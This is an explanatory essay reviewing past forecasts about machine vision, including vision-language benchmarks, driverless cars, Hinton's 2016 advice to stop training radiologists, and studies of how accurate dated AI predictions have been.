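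Tests with new pictures give stronger evidence. Mayne, in *Vision Models at the Frontier*, recalls showing an early model a character behind a barrier and asking whether the character could see the person on the other side. The model answered no when the barrier was too tall to see over and yes when it was low enough, though Mayne gives no success rate. This is the same kind of inference as working out what the man on the scale can't see.

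Newer models can still misread unfamiliar jokes. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) includes a meme that pairs a picture of Obama putting a medal on himself with a Bangla caption about guests. Grok-4.1 identified Obama but took the meme as encouragement to work hard. The researchers selected this example to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often models fail. A weak grasp of Bangla could also be as much to blame as a weak grasp of the picture.

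If GPT-4's explanation counts as understanding, success came a little over ten years after the essay. Karpathy didn't specify in the essay what he meant by "very, very far", so it's unclear whether this refutes him. In 2012 many people would probably have considered ten years far away.

Karpathy's claim about how a machine could learn to understand a scene fared worse. GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text and images, which is close to an approach that others had proposed and Karpathy had doubted. It had no body, and nobody arranged its training to resemble a person's experience. But Karpathy was right that the form of the data would matter. People had already explained in writing how scales work, what embarrasses others and how presidents usually behave, so a model could learn these things without experiencing them.

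AlexNet contributed only part of this progress. The first automatic captioning systems depended directly on networks like it, but most of the knowledge needed to understand the joke came from language models.

Researchers still disagree about embodiment, though part of the argument is now about what vision is for. A reply published by Brown University (2026) to the claim that computer vision's sole purpose is to guide action lists uses that need no body, such as precise measurement, film effects and the study of animal behaviour.

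### What the best models still get wrong

By late 2026, models could explain many complicated pictures but still made mistakes on simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

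The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but use different names, wording or pictures. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of earlier models had failed. They also required that at least three of four people solve the original without help from a computer.

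They ran every question six times and calculated how likely a model was to be right on four tries at each of a family's four questions, or 16 tries in all. If the model gave c correct answers out of six to a question, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Six correct answers give 15/15 = 1, five give 5/15 and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product over its four questions, so a single wrong answer among 24 lowers it from 100 percent to 33.

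| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

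The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but an average of only 86 percent correctly on every try.

These scores don't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models. Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to answer the variants or to repeat the test. A person with that accuracy, whose errors were independent, would get 16 right in a row only about 21 percent of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). This calculation shows how demanding the standard is, but it doesn't estimate how people would do, because their errors are probably not independent.

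Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. People found the vision questions easiest and those on mathematics and language hardest, while the reverse was true of the models. A language model classified the errors by cause, and a second one put the share for perception at 72 percent. The share also depends on the mix of questions, 58 percent of which came with a picture.

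Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues set Gemini 4 Carbon to reason less, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. More reasoning is unlikely to help a model that has misread where an arrow points.

But newer versions have improved quickly. On the vision questions, Claude Fable rose from 30.5 percent in version 5.1 to 62.4 percent in version 5.2, and GPT Astra from 73.9 percent in version 6 to 90.2 percent in version 6.2.

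*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) tested older general models, from 2024 and 2025, on traditional vision tasks such as finding objects, outlining them and judging depth. Most of these models can only answer in text, so the researchers turned each task into a series of questions. To locate a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into a grid, asked the model which cells contained any part of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated the process on what was left.

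The general models did worse than specialised systems on every task, and were better at identifying objects than at judging their shape and distance. The specialised systems have no bodies either, so the gap is poor evidence that machines need a body to see in three dimensions. The difference may come from training on web text, which seldom describes exactly where things are. Karpathy's list includes problems that web text often covers, such as knowing that people can be touchy about their weight, and problems it rarely covers, such as telling whether a particular shoe is on a scale or just behind it.

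### More combinations than any collection can hold

Some researchers expected errors like these to persist however much data the models had. Yuille and Liu argued in 2018 that the set of possible real-world images is infinite, so no dataset, "no matter how big", can represent it. They expected deep networks to face a combinatorial explosion as vision tasks became more complex.

As a rough illustration, suppose a scene contains five objects, and each can be any of 1,000 kinds, seen from one of ten angles in one of ten kinds of light. Each object then has 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible appearances, and the whole scene has 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵. A collection of 100 billion images, the largest that Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used in 2025, could contain at most one in 100 trillion of these scenes. Moving the objects or partly hiding one behind another would add still more scenes.

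Yuille and Liu gave examples of what goes wrong when a dataset leaves out combinations. Early programs found fish in Caltech-101 easily because only the fish had water behind them. In an experiment with a computer-generated sofa, a standard detector's average precision ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the camera's position. They also worried about rare but important events, such as a baby sitting in the road, which driving datasets almost never contain.

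They were not hostile to deep networks, and they complained of hearing confident claims that such networks could "never" do things they could already do. But two of the three limits they described in 2018 now look dated. They wrote that networks were mostly built for single tasks and that almost all needed annotated data. Four years later, Flamingo performed many tasks without data annotated for the purpose.

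The argument about combinations is harder to settle. People haven't seen all 10²⁵ scenes either, but they manage by recognising a sofa and a camera angle separately and combining them. Zhu and colleagues' face detector similarly combined parts in arrangements not found in any training face. Yuille and Liu described deep networks as large dictionaries of image patterns that could fill the gaps between examples but not go far beyond them. They considered it an open question whether networks could learn to separate the different properties of a scene.

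Image generators provide some evidence that networks can recombine what they have learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet on whether these programs could draw odd combinations on request, such as a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. One early attempt got two of five pictures right, and Google's Imagen 3 got three right in late 2024. But drawing a requested scene is a different task from interpreting an unknown one, and a program can try again until a picture comes out well.

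The results of Kelly and colleagues lend some support to both sides. A model that failed one question in a family usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries, so it rarely lacked the skill entirely. But different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with only 11 in 324 for the other three questions. The researchers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic and had clear answers. Something about that arrangement evidently made networks from three different companies fail, as Yuille and Liu would have expected. The best models now rarely fail in this way, even on questions chosen to expose such failures. In 2018, Yuille and Liu doubted that networks of this general kind could get so far.

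## Forecasts about work that depends on perception: driving and radiology

Other forecasters asked which jobs machines would take over as machine vision improved. In 2004, eight years before AlexNet, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that people would still be needed to drive in traffic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, encouraged by deep networks' results with images, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Levy and Murnane are now remembered as too pessimistic and Hinton as too optimistic, although both forecasts have often been retold imprecisely.

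### A left turn against oncoming traffic

Levy and Murnane wrote *The New Division of Labor* to work out which tasks computers would leave to people. In the chapter "Why People Still Matter", they ranked tasks by how well rules can describe them. Arithmetic is at one end, and approving a mortgage is near it, because a credit score predicts fairly well whether the applicant will repay. Tasks that people do by recognising patterns, without being able to explain how, are at the other end.

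Their example was a truck driver, who takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and vibrations. They wrote that a programmer could begin with a video camera and other sensors, but that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate what the driver does when turning left against oncoming traffic.

The argument holds only if a programmer has to state the rules. That was already doubtful in 2004, since LeNet had been reading cheques for years without anybody writing rules for the shape of a 7. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University had trained a small network to steer a van by copying a human driver. But keeping to a road is much easier than judging a gap in traffic, which no learning program had come close to doing by 2004.

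Levy and Murnane were also more careful than their critics suggest. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two of Levy's colleagues at MIT, quote the passage in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*. In it, Levy and Murnane say that putting such knowledge into software is enormously difficult "at present", except in highly structured situations, and conclude that computers "cannot easily substitute" for people in jobs like truck driving. Later accounts dropped these qualifications. An extract from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*, published by WBUR (2012), says only that Levy and Murnane thought computers could not take over driving. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, say they asserted that driving is "insusceptible to automation". Aeppel (2015), in *What Clever Robots Mean for Jobs*, says they called driverless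 cars "impossible". Levy told Aeppel that he wasn't happy to be singled out.

### From the desert to city streets

At first, events supported the economists. In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best one broke down within eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course of 132 miles. The winner, a Volkswagen from Stanford called Stanley, took just under seven hours.

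In 2007 DARPA followed its desert contest with one that included traffic. Driverless cars shared the streets of a disused air base with cars driven by people. To qualify, the driverless cars had to turn left through gaps in a line of oncoming cars. Several managed it, three years after the book came out, although at low speed and on a closed course.

Google announced its own project in October 2010. *Leave the Driving to It*, in American Scientist, reported that Google's seven cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person on board who seldom had to intervene, and about 1,000 miles with no intervention. Brynjolfsson told Aeppel that the news made him realise "something had changed". He and McAfee used Levy and Murnane's example as their main illustration of how far computers had exceeded expectations.

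Google's cars avoided much of the perception problem by using lasers and maps. AlexNet played no part in this, since it was still two years away.

### Lasers, maps and learned vision

A **lidar** sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after t seconds, the object that reflected it is at a distance of

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. Repeating the measurement a moment later shows how fast the object is approaching. If a left turn takes five seconds and an oncoming car is travelling at 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres an hour, the gap must be at least 70 metres. A camera image contains no direct measure of that distance, so a program has to infer it.

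Detailed maps also helped. Google's staff first drove each route to record the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car then mainly had to detect whatever was not on the map, and it could use the recorded position of each light to find it. Mapped routes were closer to the "highly structured situations" that Levy and Murnane had made an exception for.

Lidar and maps do not identify objects. Stanley had already used some learned vision. Its program used a Gaussian mixture to model the colours of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then searched the camera picture for the same colours farther ahead. Deep networks later took over much of the object recognition. Alex Krizhevsky helped develop them for Google's cars and co-wrote *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection with Deep Network Cascades* (2015), which describes a detector that could process 15 pictures a second.

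A fatal accident in March 2018 showed why recognition still mattered. One of Uber's test cars hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. But the program classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The person assigned to supervise the car was not watching the road.

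Even a car that identifies everything correctly has to decide what to do. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Krizhevsky and two colleagues at Waymo, formerly Google's car project, trained a network to imitate human drivers. Its input was an overhead drawing of the road on which other programs had already marked the surrounding vehicles as boxes. Thirty million examples, about 60 days of driving, were not enough, so the team had to add artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, and penalties for collisions. Levy and Murnane were therefore right that a left turn involves more than anyone could easily put into rules, and Waymo's engineers dealt with this partly by training networks on examples.

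No experiment has measured how much lidar, maps and learned vision each contribute to a whole taxi service. The order of events suggests that lidar and maps were enough for impressive test drives with a person ready to take over. Removing that person took another decade, during which deep networks improved both recognition and prediction. Waymo still uses lidar, maps and learned vision. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company's plans for a German service, announced in August 2026, start with mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers. Tesla has tried to use cameras instead of lidar, but its standard driver-assistance system needs a person to supervise it.

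### Driverless cars that came late

"Self-driving" covers very different systems, which engineers classify by level of automation, as Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* explains. At Level 2, the system assists a human driver, who remains responsible. At Level 4, it drives alone within a limited area or set of conditions, as Waymo's taxis do. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can.

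After Google's announcement, many forecasters expected too much too soon. Strether (2020), in *Insurance Companies Flag "Driver Disengagement" as Factor in Robot Car Safety*, recalls that in 2016 the heads of Tesla, Uber, Lyft and Ford all predicted Level 5 cars within five years. Ford had actually promised only Level 4 taxis by 2021, but it missed that date too. The table shows some of the more specific forecasts.

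| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2015 | John Leonard, MIT | No driverless cars on busy city streets in his lifetime | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| 2015 | Henrik Christensen, Georgia Tech | Most truck drivers will have lost those jobs in ten years | The United States still had about two million heavy-truck drivers |
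| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides will be driverless within five years | Almost none were |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |

Leonard and Christensen are professors of robotics, and both forecasts appear in Aeppel's article of February 2015. Leonard had filmed his daily commute to collect situations that would confuse a computer, including a left turn in traffic. He compared a ride Google had given him in one of its cars to the Wright brothers' first flight, which was remarkable but came long before commercial air travel. Leonard was 49, so his forecast allowed several decades, but it failed in nine years. Christensen's forecast was too optimistic. Frey and Osborne had also argued in 2013 that truck driving would "soon be automated".

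The most moderate forecast came from Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, who said in 2017 that safe left turns would take five to ten years to perfect, according to *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017). He thought the difficulty was predicting what other drivers and pedestrians would do. Three years later, Waymo's cars were making such turns in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Pratt didn't say what would count as perfecting them, so it is unclear whether Waymo has done so.

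By 2022 opinion had turned pessimistic again. ProgramBusiness' *Self-Driving Cars* (2022), a reposted Bloomberg article, describes mounting losses and growing criticism from industry pioneers such as Anthony Levandowski. It opens with a woman in San Francisco who lived on a dead-end street where dozens of Waymo cars kept turning round. But Waymo began to expand rapidly soon after the article appeared.

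Waymo served the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, which include more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest local fleets total at least 3,600 cars. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in one week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

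California publishes the most precise figures. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which affects the cost of replacing a taxi driver even if the cars drive perfectly.

These figures show that computers can drive in traffic. What Levy and Murnane wrote is harder to refute, because they said "at present" in 2004 and gave no date by which that might change. Their book was about jobs, and the example held up well as career advice, since someone who became a truck driver in 2004 could still be one 22 years later. Levy told Aeppel in 2015 that machines would take over such tasks more slowly than many people predicted, and he has been right about trucks so far.

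### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, in *Fortune*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that nobody objected. The logic seemed compelling because deep learning had just transformed image recognition and radiologists look at images.

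Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Deep learning could beat radiologists at reading scans without making them unnecessary, and the advice makes sense only if hospitals would soon need no new ones. The length of training also matters. An American who entered medical school in 2017 would have qualified as a radiologist in 2026 at the earliest, when Hinton's ten years ended. A doctor who wrote about the forecast in The New Republic in 2024 was an undergraduate when Hinton made it and in the second year of specialist training when the article appeared.

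The first results seemed to support the prediction. In November 2017 a Stanford team led by Pranav Rajpurkar presented CheXNet, a convolutional network with 121 layers, trained first on ImageNet and then on about 112,000 chest X-rays. On 420 test X-rays, it recognised pneumonia slightly better than the average of four radiologists, with an F1 score of 43.5 percent against their 38.7 percent. F1 combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct. Both scores are low partly because the radiologists often disagreed about what the X-rays showed. They also worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally consult.

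A later Swedish trial called MASAI tested software in actual screening, with about 106,000 women. The software rated every mammogram for cancer risk, but radiologists still made the decisions. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two normally read them all. This procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual one, without significantly more false alarms. It also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

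General-purpose models were less reliable than specialised ones. On 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam*, a 2025 test, qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly and trainees 45 percent. GPT-5 scored 30 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 51 percent within about two months. The models of late 2026 are probably better still.

The number of radiologists grew. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016. Mayo may not be typical, since the American College of Radiology expects the total supply of radiologists to rise by only 26 percent over 30 years, or less than 1 percent a year. But radiologists earned an average of 571,000 dollars in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so hospitals evidently had enough work for them.

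### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

One reason is that most of the software does only one job. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. A typical one looks for one kind of abnormality or measures one organ. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves the radiologist who helped develop it 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), but someone still has to check nearby organs, such as the liver, for tumours.

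Software that does well on scans from one hospital may also do worse elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, then measured how often it scored a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing would give 50 percent. The network reached 93.1 percent on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 81.5 percent on X-rays from Indiana.

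Part of the explanation was a shortcut. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. As a result, about 91 percent of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from the National Institutes. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai picture the higher score. Counting ties as half, its result would be

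0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated almost the same figure. They also found that a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9 percent of the time, using details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. A classifier could have used the backgrounds in the Asirra photographs in the same way, but a mistake there would not have harmed a patient.

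Liability discourages hospitals from letting software work alone. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue and an insurer pays. It is less clear who pays if no doctor looked at the scan. One company does take responsibility for its software's diagnoses. Its program IDx-DR, which American regulators authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them, but it is limited to that one disease and that kind of image.

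Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work. They discuss cases with other doctors, choose the right scan for a patient, supervise technicians, teach, and use live images to guide needles and tubes. A contributor to the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* claims that radiology is mostly such image-guided procedures. That goes too far, but a Canadian study of three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If software did all of this instantly and the rest of the work grew with the number of patients, the same staff could treat at most

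1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

times as many patients. Hospitals could then employ fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew more slowly than that, and faster, cheaper readings may encourage doctors to order more.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. This narrower forecast is much more plausible, and the Swedish trial supports it. But it gives no reason to stop training radiologists, which was the part of the original forecast that people could act on. Hospitals were still recruiting radiologists when the five-year limit passed in 2021 and when the ten-year limit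 passed in November 2026.

### The record of dated AI forecasts

These forecasts were not unusually careless. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 published predictions of when machines would match humans in general intelligence, a much broader goal than recognising images or driving. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

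Armstrong and Sotala expected AI forecasts to have a poor record. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when a task recurs often and they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but somebody who predicts human-level AI may wait decades and has no earlier cases to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that depends on steady work, which people can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Many forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power without showing that no new ideas would be necessary.

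Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of those put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

That comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument, not whether the person making it was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, whose dates for speech technology were also too early, therefore counted as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by occupation.

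| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years (percent) | Predicted AI in more than 75 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54 | 8 |
| Other AI researchers | 27 | 23 |
| Futurists | 47 | 20 |
| Others | 13 | 50 |

The groups are small, so a few people could change these percentages considerably. But people who worked on human-level AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

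Published forecasts may also be a biased sample. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, compares them with surveys of similar people. The dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later on average, as one would expect if people with surprising views are keener to announce them.

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had already failed, all because their dates for human-level AI were too early. A date that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI exists, so the collection can't show whether experts were generally too hopeful or too cautious. The best evidence that their timing was unreliable is how widely they disagreed, which Grace's correction doesn't affect. Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so at least one of the two will be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever human-level AI arrives.
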